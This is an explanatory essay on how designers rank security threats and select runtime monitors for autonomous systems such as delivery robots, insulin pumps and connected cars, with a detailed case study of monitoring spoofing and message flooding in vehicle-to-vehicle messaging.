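# Choosing which security threats to monitor at runtime in autonomous systems

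## What a threat ranking does and what a runtime monitor can see

An autonomous system makes decisions in software without a human controlling each step. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection rovers, many drones and spacecraft, and the AI agents that act on company networks. Most of them depend on radio or network links, and an adversary who gets in through one can steal data or cause physical harm. Luckcuck points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that a security failure can cause a safety failure, which can kill people if the machine moves among them.

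Runtime monitors are small programs or circuits that read events from a running system and raise an alarm when something breaks a rule. An adversary can attack any real system in more ways than its designers can write monitors for, so the designers have to choose which attacks to monitor. They usually rank the possible attacks by how likely and how harmful they are, then start from the top. This is sensible, but the ranking doesn't measure how visible an attack is in the events a monitor reads, and some of the worst attacks hardly show up there.

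### Listing the threats

A threat is something an adversary might do that could harm the system. In *The threats to our products*, a paper for Microsoft's product teams, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) distinguish threats from vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse with them. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes a threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder actually does to exploit that weakness. For a delivery robot that receives its orders by radio, the threat is that someone could send it false orders, the vulnerability is that the robot doesn't check who sent an order, and an attack occurs when someone transmits a false one.

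The same paper introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six threat classes that engineers still use. The descriptions below follow the current wording in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. The third column lists the security property each class violates, taken from an older Microsoft chart. The robot examples are invented.

| Class | What the adversary does | Property violated | On the delivery robot |
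|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | A stranger's laptop poses as the dispatch centre |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Someone alters the stored street map |
| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | Non-repudiation | An operator wipes the record of a command |
| Information disclosure | Leaks data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality | Camera footage of customers' doorsteps gets out |
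| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability | Junk messages flood the radio link |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights the system should refuse | Authorization | A customer's account acquires the power to steer |

Engineers go through a diagram of the system and ask whether each STRIDE class applies to each component and connection. The classes overlap a good deal. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an intruder who elevates his privileges and then uses them to tamper with data, and acknowledges that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. Microsoft's current guidance adds that STRIDE can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. STRIDE also doesn't rank the threats.

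### Putting them in order

To rank threats, an analyst judges the likelihood and consequence of each one. Likelihood is how probable it is that someone will carry out the threat successfully, and consequence is how much harm would follow. Many sources call consequence "impact". A risk score combines likelihood and consequence into one grade or number.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies, breaks likelihood into steps. Assessors first grade the chance that an adversary will try, going by the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. They then grade the chance that an attempt, once under way, does harm, and combine the two grades. They do all this for a fixed period, such as the next year. For consequence they use a five-step scale that runs from negligible effects to multiple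 catastrophic ones. A risk matrix then turns the pair of grades into a risk score:

| Consequence | Likelihood high or very high | Likelihood moderate | Likelihood low | Likelihood very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| **High** | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Moderate** | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
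| **Very low** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

High and very high likelihood share a column here because NIST scores them identically. Consequence affects the ranking more than likelihood does, so an unlikely threat with catastrophic consequences ranks in the middle, above a near-certain threat with minor consequences, which stays at the bottom. A grid this coarse can also put two threats in the wrong order.

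The bigger weakness is in the likelihood grades. NIST states in a footnote that its likelihood is a score, not a likelihood in the statistical sense. Assessors assign it based on the available evidence, their experience and expert judgement. They can count past events when grading storms and disk failures, but not when grading an adversary who has never attacked this kind of robot.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

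A runtime monitor takes a trace, the sequence of events so far, and checks it against a property, a precise statement of how the system should behave. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) note in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that this check requires no model of the system's internals, which suits autonomous machines whose software nobody can fully inspect.

Properties cover a whole run, past and future, and a trace covers only the part that has already happened. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with this mismatch by giving the monitor three possible answers:

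- "violated", if no possible continuation of the trace could satisfy the property;
- "satisfied", if every possible continuation would satisfy it;
- "not yet known", in all other cases.

Suppose the property is that the robot carries out no drive command until an operator has logged in. In linear temporal logic, the notation most researchers in this field use, this is written ¬drive U login, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". When the robot powers up and reports its battery level, the verdict is "not yet known". If an operator then logs in, the verdict becomes permanently "satisfied", because no later event can put a drive command before that first login. If a drive command comes first, the verdict becomes permanently "violated", even if an operator logs in one second later. If the robot sits in its depot for a week with neither event, the verdict is still "not yet known". A monitor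 with only two verdicts would have to record that week as a pass or a failure, and Bauer and colleagues argue that either would be misleading.

The monitor for this property is a machine with three states, one for each answer. It stores its current state and looks up the next one when an event arrives. Bauer and colleagues show how to generate such machines automatically with the fewest possible states, and prove that they report a violation at the first event that makes it certain.

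The example also shows that a monitor detects only violations of the property it checks. Once the operator has logged in, a thief who takes over the open session can drive the robot away and the verdict will still be "satisfied". Detecting the takeover requires a different property. Someone who records the robot's unencrypted radio traffic from across the street causes no event on the robot, so no property over the robot's events can detect the recording, however high information disclosure ranks.

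Some properties never produce a verdict. A monitor checking that "however long the robot runs, it will always report its position again" can return "not yet known" forever, because any silence might still end and any series of reports might still stop. Ferrando and Cardoso point out that such a monitor wastes memory and processing power on a machine that has little of either, and they build monitors that detect when a verdict is no longer possible and shut themselves down. Adding a deadline is often a better remedy. "The robot reports its position at least every two seconds" is violated as soon as more than two seconds pass without a report, and Bauer and colleagues extend their method to timed properties like this.

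### Why nobody can monitor everything

Attackers combine steps and vary them. NIST observes that risks generally come about through a series of events, and that attackers can exploit some weaknesses only after exploiting others. The number of combinations grows quickly, with twenty distinct steps making 6,840 ordered chains of three. Attackers also react to defences by waiting longer, picking an easier target, spending more, or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A designer can respond with broader rules that catch many variants, but these also match more innocent behaviour. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the detection rules that security teams run on network traffic, found that rules built on general characteristics significantly increased analysts' workload.

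Monitors also use computing power, often on the same small processor that controls the machine. Khan, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Protection of Real-Time Critical Control Applications Against Known Threats*, considered an insulin pump that measures a patient's blood glucose and doses accordingly. CAPEC, a public catalogue, listed about 600 known attacks at the time. Khan and colleagues argued that comparing the running pump's behaviour with each attack could take so long that the pump missed its deadlines.

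Human attention is also limited. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected the output of one detection tool in one company's network for a week. Six of the tool's rules produced 15,060 alerts, including those from an attack the researchers had simulated. At five minutes per alert, one person would need 1,255 hours to read them, and the company also ran other tools.

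Better detectors help less than one might expect, for a reason that Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out with a piece of elementary probability. Suppose one event in a million belongs to an attack. The monitor raises an alarm on 99% of attack events and, by mistake, on 0.1% of innocent ones. A million events then contain:

- 1 attack event, which yields 0.99 true alarms on average;
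- 999,999 innocent events, which yield about 1,000 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000), or about one in a thousand. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)].

Perfect detection would barely change the result, because it would add only 0.01 true alarms for every thousand false ones. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a thousandfold, to one in a million. On a robot that handles a hundred messages a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every ten seconds.

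Axelsson's own example was a small office network that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He acknowledged assuming the attack rates, and he treated all intrusions as one kind. His conclusion holds even if those assumptions are quite inaccurate, because innocent events outnumber attacks so heavily. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* still lists the base rate as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts have seen so many false alarms that they miss real ones.

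Some experimental evidence suggests that people get worse at judging alarms when real attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on frequent attacks caught more attacks and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones.

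Autonomous systems often have no analyst on hand, so an alarm triggers a response directly. The same arithmetic applies, but false alarms can then make a robot stop in the middle of the pavement every ten seconds.

### Choosing within a budget

Uetz and colleagues treat the analysts' time as a budget: analysts take the alerts in order of risk score and stop when their time runs out. Designers have a budget to spend earlier, when they decide which monitors to build. The budget may be processor time, money, tolerable false alarms or some mixture of these. The problem is to find the set of monitors that prevents the most expected harm without exceeding it. For a set of monitors S, with the sum running over all the threats,

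harm avoided = Σ likelihood × consequence × chance of timely detection with S,

and the designer looks for the S that makes this largest while the total cost of S stays within the limit. The formula assumes that detection in time prevents all the harm. If it prevents only part, each term shrinks accordingly.

The last factor can overturn the ranking. Here are four invented threats to the delivery robot, with likelihood as a probability per year and consequence in thousands of dollars. Each threat has one available monitor, all the monitors cost the same, and the budget covers two.

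| Threat | Likelihood | Consequence | Risk score | Chance of timely detection | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged position signals | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Malicious software update | 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Flooding of the radio link | 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 0.9 | 18.0 |
| Replay of old drive commands | 0.20 | 60 | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

Monitoring for the two threats with the highest risk scores, forged signals and malicious updates, avoids $8,500 of expected harm a year. Monitoring for the two lowest-ranked threats, flooding and replay, avoids $27,600 because they are easier to detect. A flood is obvious, and a monitor can recognize a replayed command by its old sequence number, whereas forged signals that drift slowly look like normal sensor error and a malicious update can disable the software that would report it.

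The malicious update is now an unmonitored threat, meaning the designers identified it but built no monitor for it. It still accounts for $25,000 of expected harm a year, and money to address it is probably best spent on prevention, such as having the robot refuse any update without a valid signature.

The choice of monitor depends on detection chances that designers often have to guess. If the chance of catching forged signals in time were above 0.32 instead of 0.2, the monitor for forged signals would replace the one for replay. The multiplication also needs real quantities. NIST's guide gives numbers for its grades, such as 8 for "high" and 2 for "low", but it doesn't imply that a threat scored 8 is four times as probable as one scored 2. A product of such scores can look much more exact than it is.

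One monitor may also cover several threats. Suppose a monitor uses wheel movements and camera images to check that the robot stays on its planned route, and catches half of the forged signals and half of the replayed commands. It avoids 15 + 6 = 21 thousand dollars of harm. If it costs the same as the others, the best pair becomes the route monitor and the flood monitor, which together avoid 39 thousand dollars of harm.

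### Precursors, effects and time

The route monitor covers a broad range of attacks because it watches for an effect, an observable change that an attack produces whatever method the attacker used. A monitor can instead watch for a precursor, an observable event that tends to come before the harmful step. For example, to make the insulin pump give a wrong dose, an attacker must first gain access to the controller and then change a command or its data. A monitor could watch for a precursor, such as an unfamiliar device connecting to the controller, or for an effect, such as a computed dose beyond the safe limit.

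Khan and colleagues based their quick check on the effect of an attack. It raises an alarm if the new dose exceeds the maximum single dose, if it would take the day's total over the daily maximum, or if the patient's glucose is already too low for any insulin. With these three comparisons, the monitor doesn't need a long list of ways to corrupt a dose. The check does not distinguish an attack from a programming error, but the difference matters little to the patient. All three conditions guard against too much insulin, so the check misses an attack that makes the pump withhold insulin. Effect monitors cover only the effects that someone has defined, so some designers instead compare the system with a full specification of correct behaviour.

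Precursors give an earlier but weaker warning, since most of them also happen innocently, so it helps to combine them. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these justifies an investigation alone, but all three on one computer within a day suggest that malicious software is sending data out. They tested this kind of reasoning on eight sets of alerts, scoring each alert by its severity and by how many other alerts occurred around it and how varied and unusual those were. The chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one averaged 0.92 with the combined score, against 0.72 with severity alone and 0.5 in random order. Seven of the eight sets came from test environments, so the figure for a working company could well be lower.

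Whichever kind of sign a monitor watches, the alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it:

detection time + response time < time to harm.

Detection time runs from the start of the attack to the alarm, response time from the alarm until the system is safe, and time to harm from the start of the attack to the damage. Suppose forged signals turn the delivery robot towards a road three metres away, and it moves at 1.5 metres a second. It will reach the road in two seconds. If the route monitor needs 0.8 seconds of readings to tell a real deviation from noise, and the brakes need 0.5 seconds to stop the robot, it stops with 0.7 seconds to spare. If the alarm instead goes to a remote operator who takes ten seconds to look at it, the robot reaches the road before the operator sees the alarm. The "chance of timely detection" in the budget formula therefore depends on both the monitor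 and the response.

Khan and colleagues designed their pump monitor around this limit. The quick dose check runs first. If it finds a violation, the pump enters a safe mode before a slower analysis identifies the attack. In their simulation, which ran three attack scenarios on a single laptop, the quick check fitted easily within a 0.1-second control cycle. They expected a real pump to run the monitor on a separate machine, which would add communication time.

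Designers can also increase the time available for detection, the other side of the inequality. Microsoft's guidance treats slowing an attacker down as a worthwhile defence because it gives defenders time to detect the intrusion. On the robot, a speed limit can do this. At 0.75 metres a second, the robot takes four seconds to reach the road, so even a monitor that needs three seconds of readings is fast enough.

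## Messages between self-driving vehicles: choosing two threats out of six

Self-driving vehicles can send each other their position and speed by radio. This helps them avoid collisions, but an adversary can cause one by sending false messages or blocking real ones. In *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages* (2023), Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues considered the six STRIDE classes of threat to these messages and selected two, spoofing and denial of service. Their risk scores explain only part of this selection. They proved some properties of the message software in advance and wrote a runtime monitor for a property they could not prove. They tested the monitor in simulations that included heavy traffic but, as described, no attacker.

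### What the vehicles send

A Cooperative Awareness Message is a short broadcast that gives the sender's position, speed, acceleration and heading. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets the rules for sending it. Every 100 milliseconds, a car checks whether it has turned by 4 degrees, moved 4 metres or changed speed by 0.5 metres a second since its last message. It sends a new message if it has, or if a full second has passed, so it sends between one and ten messages a second. Volkswagen has sold cars with this equipment in Europe since 2019, according to Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes*.

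The messages are unencrypted, because every vehicle in range should be able to read them. The sender adds a digital signature, computed from the message and a secret key, and receivers check it against the sender's certificate. A valid signature shows that the certificate's holder sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the contents can still be false. For example, a car with a hijacked speed sensor will sign false speeds.

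### Where the method came from

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. People who do it often struggle to decide which security properties are worth proving, while threat analysts usually describe threats in ordinary language rather than as checkable statements. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues (2019) combined threat analysis with formal verification in *Using Threat Analysis Techniques to Guide Formal Verification*, with the same vehicle messages as their example.

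*Security-Minded Verification of Space Systems* (Maple, Bradbury and colleagues, 2020) set out the detailed procedure, called security-minded verification, a year later, using the example of a satellite that docks with another to resupply it. In the example, an adversary has taken over the satellite waiting for supplies and made it "anti-cooperative". That satellite could keep rotating so that the approaching satellite wasted fuel, or back away and draw the approaching satellite out of its orbit. The researchers wrote one property that limits the fuel spent on docking and another that keeps the approaching satellite's final orbit within a set percentage of the planned one. Both properties describe the effects of an attack, so they apply however the adversary took control.

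Maple and colleagues graded the likelihood of an attack by who might carry it out. They rated it high for a hostile state, medium for an insider with privileged access and low for a commercial competitor, and stressed that these grades were only examples. They didn't build runtime monitors. The 2023 paper added them and brought the method back to road vehicles.

### From one use case to eleven graded threats

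The analysis starts with a use case, which is one purpose the system serves. Farrell and colleagues chose collision avoidance, in which cars use each other's messages to predict a crash and slow down. They acknowledged that a complete analysis would repeat the work for every relevant use case, such as overtaking or making way for an ambulance.

They then listed possible attackers: lone outsiders, insiders, groups that form around some event, established groups such as terrorists, competitors, business partners and states. The same attack can do more damage when the attacker is better equipped. For instance, a lone outsider may manage to flood vehicles with messages only briefly, while a group with money can keep the flood going.

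Next came four abuse cases, each describing something an attacker might want to achieve:

- cause a collision;
- clear traffic from the attacker's own route by reporting congestion there;
- steer a vehicle to a place where it is easier to steal, for example by inventing roadworks;
- get priority in traffic by posing as an emergency vehicle.

To turn these aims into threats, the researchers gave each STRIDE class a meaning for vehicle messages. Spoofing, for example, became sending messages while posing as another vehicle, and denial of service became a failure to send messages within a reasonable time. They graded the consequence and likelihood of each threat and combined the grades with this risk matrix:

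| Consequence | Likelihood high | Likelihood medium | Likelihood low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | High | High | Medium |
| **Medium** | High | Medium | Low |
| **Low** | Medium | Low | Low |

Consequence here means the effect on safety, and a high grade means danger to people in the vehicle or to pedestrians nearby. The matrix treats consequence and likelihood alike, whereas NIST's gives consequence more weight. The researchers published these example grades:

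| Attacker's aim | Threat class | Consequence | Likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a collision | Spoofing | High | Medium | High |
| | Repudiation | Medium | Low | Low |
| | Denial of service | High | Medium | High |
| Clear a route | Spoofing | Low | Medium | Low |
| | Denial of service | Low | Medium | Low |
| | Elevation of privilege | Medium | Low | Low |
| Steal a vehicle | Spoofing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
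| | Repudiation | Low | Low | Low |
| | Denial of service | High | Medium | High |
| Get priority | Spoofing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| | Information disclosure | Medium | High | High |

The evidence for the grades came mostly from an earlier threat analysis of connected vehicles, ETSI's *TR 102 893* (2017). Farrell and colleagues also compared their threats with nine that ETSI had identified to check for gaps, and most matched. They excluded malicious software on the vehicle as out of scope, and replayed messages because other parts of the messaging system guard against them.

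They also ruled out jamming, in which an attacker blocks the messages with radio noise. They said only that it was out of scope, although their own table of abuse cases lists an external jammer as a way to cause a collision. This leaves out a direct form of denial of service, the threat class with the most high scores.

The comparison also showed that a threat's label can determine whether it is selected. A car that sends too few messages leaves its neighbours uninformed, so Farrell and colleagues classed this as denial of service. ETSI classed it as repudiation, because vehicles don't have to keep records of what they send. The researchers selected whole classes of threat, so they would have dropped this one under ETSI's label.

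### Why four classes dropped out

Spoofing and denial of service had several high or medium scores between them, and the researchers judged them the most relevant and important. But the scores alone would also have kept information disclosure, which scored high because an attacker could study the messages of real emergency vehicles and imitate them. Tampering has no grades at all in the published table. The researchers dropped these classes, along with repudiation and elevation of privilege, largely because of how the messaging system already works:

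- **Tampering:** changing a message in transit invalidates its signature.
- **Repudiation:** a valid signature shows that someone used the sender's secret key, so the sender can't easily deny the message. If a key leaks, the authorities can revoke its certificate.
- **Elevation of privilege:** certificates state what their holders may send, and receivers reject messages that the certificate does not permit.
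- **Information disclosure:** the messages are meant for everyone in range, so there is no secret to protect.

This is a sensible way to choose, because a threat that another safeguard already stops, even one with grave consequences, needs a monitor less urgently than one that nothing stops. However, the answer on information disclosure does not address the imitation of emergency vehicles, which was the reason information disclosure scored high. That threat remains only as part of spoofing.

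Signatures should stop most spoofing too, since an impostor lacks the other vehicle's key, but Farrell and colleagues selected it for its risk scores and because it could cause collisions. They later note that checking signatures takes time, so a car that receives more messages than it can check may act on some of them unchecked, and an impostor's message could get through. A tampered message could get through the same way, so the case for not monitoring tampering also depends on the car having time to check.

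It also depends on the signatures staying secure. The scheme the researchers considered uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. ETSI has since addressed quantum safety in a separate threat analysis, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Feature specific Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis* (2026).

### Are quick grades good enough?

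Farrell and colleagues would have preferred to grade the threats from data, but new systems have too little of it. They argued that the lack of data matters little because the scores only decide which threats get attention first. For that purpose, quick grades from experts are preferable to a long, detailed assessment.

The argument works well if the team eventually gets to every threat on the list, since a mistaken grade then only delays some of the work. It is weaker if the team stops after two classes, because a threat graded too low may never get a property or a monitor.

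Two errors of one grade each in the published likelihoods would remove the difference between spoofing, which the researchers selected, and repudiation, which they dropped. Spoofing's only high score is for causing a collision, and it depends on a medium likelihood. If the true likelihood were low, the score would fall to medium. Repudiation in the same abuse case has a medium consequence and a low likelihood. If its true likelihood were medium, its score would rise to medium, the same as spoofing's.

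The selection is still reasonable, because signatures make repudiation difficult whatever its grade. The rough scores were good enough here partly because the researchers didn't rely on them alone. On a system without such safeguards, the selection would depend more on the grades, and it would be worth checking whether small changes to them alter the result.

More careful grading wouldn't help with threats that nobody has listed. In an online summary of the work, Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their method still doesn't consider unknown threats. The team does repeat the analysis whenever it changes the system, so it can reconsider its earlier decisions.

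### What they could prove in advance

A STRIDE class has no mathematical definition, so someone has to translate each selected threat into a precise property. Farrell and colleagues did this by hand. More recently, *An Approach to Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Systems using Threat Analysis* (2026) used language-processing software to extract details from written threat analyses and generate properties from them, with a 5G vehicle communication design as its example.

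For spoofing, Farrell and colleagues modelled three vehicles driving in a line. The leader picks a speed of 1, 3 or 5 units every three time steps and broadcasts it. The last vehicle copies the leader's speed, and the middle one drives at the average of the speeds that the other two report. At the start, the middle vehicle is 10 units behind the leader and the last one 25 units behind. The safety property is that they never collide:

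□¬(m ≤ 0) ∧ □¬(t ≤ m)

Here m and t are how far the middle and last vehicles are behind the leader, □ means "always", and ∧ means "and". The researchers checked the property with SPIN, a program that explores every possible run of a model, and found that it held in every run.

They then added an attacker who could replace a speed message from the leader and one from the last vehicle with false ones. SPIN found a crash in which the attacker tells the middle vehicle that the leader is travelling at speed 1 when it is travelling at 5. The middle vehicle slows down, and the last vehicle, still matching the leader, runs into it. The model has no message signatures, so the result applies to a car that acts on messages before checking them.

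For denial of service, the researchers wrote the sending procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that a program meets its specification. They proved that the gap between consecutive messages is always at least the minimum interval and at most one second. The proof still held when they removed every assumption about the sensor readings. An attacker who feeds the car false readings can therefore make it send false messages but cannot make this procedure send them late. Another version forces the timing settings back into the permitted range if an attacker has changed them.

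They also specified when a receiving car should brake. If the latest message from a nearby vehicle is more than a second old, the car relies on its own distance sensors instead. This gives some protection against jamming, even though jamming was out of scope, because the rule applies whatever the cause of the missing messages.

However, a proof does not detect errors in the specification. In the published program, a car brakes when its stopping time, multiplied by a safety factor, is less than or equal to the time to collision. The inequality seems to be the wrong way round, because this is when the car still has time to stop. The specification contains the same inequality, so the proof does not catch this.

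### What they left to monitors

A model always leaves out some of the real world, so the researchers also generated a runtime monitor from the collision property, though they did not run it on a simulated or real vehicle. In its present form, the monitor would be of little use on the road because the property is violated only when one vehicle reaches the position of another, which means they have already crashed. That property is suitable for a proof, which rules out the crash beforehand, but a monitor has to detect an earlier sign, such as a gap too short to brake in.

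The property that Farrell and colleagues tested with a monitor is that a car should be able to check and process all the messages it receives. They explain that enough incoming messages will exceed the capacity of any device, so no proof can guarantee that the property always holds. A monitor can at least report when it fails.

The monitor watches for the overload that a flood of incoming messages produces, but their definition of denial of service covered messages that a car fails to send. They had already noted that ETSI's threat of such a flood didn't match this definition.

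### The message-queue monitor

The researchers simulated a single-lane road with a new car entering every 2.5 to 2.9 seconds. Every car broadcasts ten messages a second. The receiving car queues incoming messages and checks their signatures one at a time.

They compared two versions of the signature scheme. The more secure one uses 256-bit signatures and takes 14 milliseconds per check, and the other uses 192-bit signatures and takes 8 milliseconds. These times came from measurements on a real vehicle's communication unit, with a 792 MHz processor. In one second, a car can therefore check

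1,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 71 messages, or 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 messages.

The researchers used these numbers as limits on queue length. The property is □(queue ≤ 71) for the slower check and □(queue ≤ 125) for the faster one. They gave each car its own monitor, fed it the simulation's logs, and ran each signature scheme with at most two cars and again with at most 50.

| Signature check | Maximum cars | Events | Violations | Share of events | First violation |
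|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ms | 50 | 286,337 | 271,214 | 94.7% | 30.2 s, after 10 cars had entered |
| 14 ms | 2 | 3,595 | 0 | 0% | None |
| 8 ms | 50 | 290,343 | 195,614 | 67.3% | 48.4 s, after 16 cars had entered |
| 8 ms | 2 | 4,025 | 0 | 0% | None |

When messages arrive faster than a car can check them, its backlog grows until it passes the limit. If all ten cars are in range of each other, each receives 90 messages a second from the other nine but can check only 71. With 16 cars and the faster check, each receives 150 a second but can check only 125.

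At either limit, checking a full queue takes about a second, whether it holds 71 messages at 14 milliseconds each or 125 at 8 milliseconds. The last message therefore waits about a second for its check. In that time, the car that sent it moves about 30 metres at a typical motorway speed of 30 metres a second.

The percentages are harder to interpret because Farrell and colleagues do not report whether they reset the monitors. In the three-valued logic of Bauer and colleagues, a violation of an "always" property is permanent, so a monitor that is never reset would count every later event as a violation, even if the queue had emptied. The times of the first violations do not depend on resets, so they are probably more informative.

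Real traffic would overload a car less quickly than the simulation suggests, because most cars send fewer than ten messages a second. Bauder and colleagues drove three Volkswagen models around Ingolstadt in Germany and measured how often they sent messages. Dividing each car's checking capacity by the rates they found gives the number of neighbours it can keep up with:

| Road | Most common rates, messages per second | Neighbours with 14 ms checks | Neighbours with 8 ms checks |
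|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 2.5 to 3.3 | 21 to 28 | 37 to 50 |
| Country road | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Motorway | 5 to 10 | 7 to 14 | 12 to 25 |

Each model made the trip only once, and other manufacturers' cars may behave differently. Even so, a busy junction or a motorway jam could plausibly exceed these numbers once most cars have the equipment. A faster processor would raise them, and so would the weaker signature scheme, but that scheme gives less protection against spoofing. A defence against spoofing can therefore make denial of service easier.

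### An alarm without an attacker

According to the paper, every message in the simulations came from an ordinary car following the rules, so all 466,828 violations were false alarms. But the cars were receiving more messages than they could check. The monitor detected this overload, which both a flooding attack and a traffic jam can cause.

As with the insulin pump, the cause of the overload hardly matters for immediate safety. An overloaded car should rely less on unchecked messages and more on its own sensors, whether the excess messages come from an attacker or from ordinary traffic. Farrell and colleagues suggest that it could also check messages from the most relevant vehicles first, judging relevance by distance, speed and acceleration. ETSI also counts unintentional overload among the threats to availability, since cars that relay each other's messages can produce a flood of them without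 an attacker.

The cause of a violation matters a lot if the response is to blame someone. When the queue of one simulated car reached 72, the monitor's report identified the car that had sent the latest message. That car had sent no more than its share, and its message happened to take the queue past the limit. Revoking its certificate would have punished an innocent driver and barely reduced the load. The researchers suggest using such reports to investigate whether an attack caused the violation, but they didn't test how well this works. Telling attacks from faults and other innocent causes usually takes more evidence than the effect alone.

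The strength of an alarm as evidence of an attack also depends on the traffic. With only one other car nearby, sending ten messages a second, an attacker would have to add more than 61 a second to overload a car with the slower check, so an alarm would be a strong sign of something unusual. The alarm may already be on when the road is crowded, in which case an attack would not change the monitor's output. The published runs include no flooding attacks, so they cannot be used to measure how often the monitor would detect one. A better test would add a flooding car at several traffic densities and compare the alarms with those from the same traffic without it.

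A monitor could also look for the cause of the overload by counting messages from each sender. The standard allows each car at most ten messages a second, so this monitor would flag one car sending a hundred a second but not many cars each sending within the limit. An attacker could evade it by spreading the flood over many false identities. The monitor would also have to count messages before checking their signatures, while the senders are still unverified. It would probably work best alongside the queue monitor.

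Neither monitor would detect jamming. When an attacker blocks the radio, no messages arrive, so the queue empties and the property still holds. Detecting the silence requires another monitor, which could raise an alarm when a neighbour sends nothing for more than a second. That monitor would also raise false alarms, because a car that turns off the road and drives out of range goes silent too.

### How a second sensor makes a collision harder to cause

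After finding the spoofing attack in their three-vehicle model, Farrell and colleagues gave the two followers LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A follower now stops if the vehicle in front is less than 10 units away and accelerates to a speed of 5 if the gap is more than 25 units. Otherwise, it responds to messages as before. With this rule, the same attacker could no longer cause a crash in the model. The researchers had to adjust the starting positions and distance thresholds to get this result, so it does not show that these thresholds would be safe on a real road.

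They drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps needed to reach it, to show why the second sensor helps. To cause a collision by spoofing, an attacker must:

1. send so many messages that the car can't check them all in time; and
2. send a message with false information in another vehicle's name; and
3. blind or deceive the car's own sensors, if it compares their readings with the messages.

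For the flood and the false message, the attacker can either bring a malicious vehicle to the scene or remotely break into vehicles already there. The only way the tree lists to attack the sensors is to bring a vehicle with the right equipment. Because of the LIDAR, a remote attacker therefore has to come to the road or send someone.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of creating a large enough flood of messages, a 50% chance of getting a false message accepted once the car is overloaded, and a 20% chance of deceiving the LIDAR after that. The attack would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without the LIDAR and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 with it. The benefit would be smaller if the steps were linked, for example if anyone able to bring a flooding vehicle could easily equip it to blind sensors too.

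Farrell and colleagues judged that the attack's consequence remains high but its likelihood becomes low, which lowers its risk score in their matrix from high to medium.

The tree also shows a second use for the queue monitor. The long queue that reveals a flooding attack also comes before a spoofed collision, because the attacker has to overload the car before the car will act on an unchecked message. An alarm could make the car stop acting on unchecked messages before the false one arrives.

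## Road vehicles: scoring attacks and choosing where to monitor

An attacker can send a car false messages from other vehicles, but can also get in through its mobile data connection, its Bluetooth or the socket where a workshop plugs in a diagnostic computer. An autonomous car contains 70 to 100 small computers, called electronic control units (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023, *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*). They run the brakes, locks and screens and exchange messages over shared wiring.

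Many carmakers assess threats to these units under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021. Assessors using the standard grade how easy an attack would be rather than how likely it is. The grade depends heavily on what kind of attacker they assume, and it doesn't show where in the car to put a monitor.

### Grading effort in place of likelihood

The standard calls this grade attack feasibility. *Attack Feasibility*, an explanation of the term by the software company itemis, argues that attackers choose the path that takes the least effort, so assessors should rate how much effort an attack requires.

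The standard leaves the rating method open and offers three examples. The most detailed gives an attack points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
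| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

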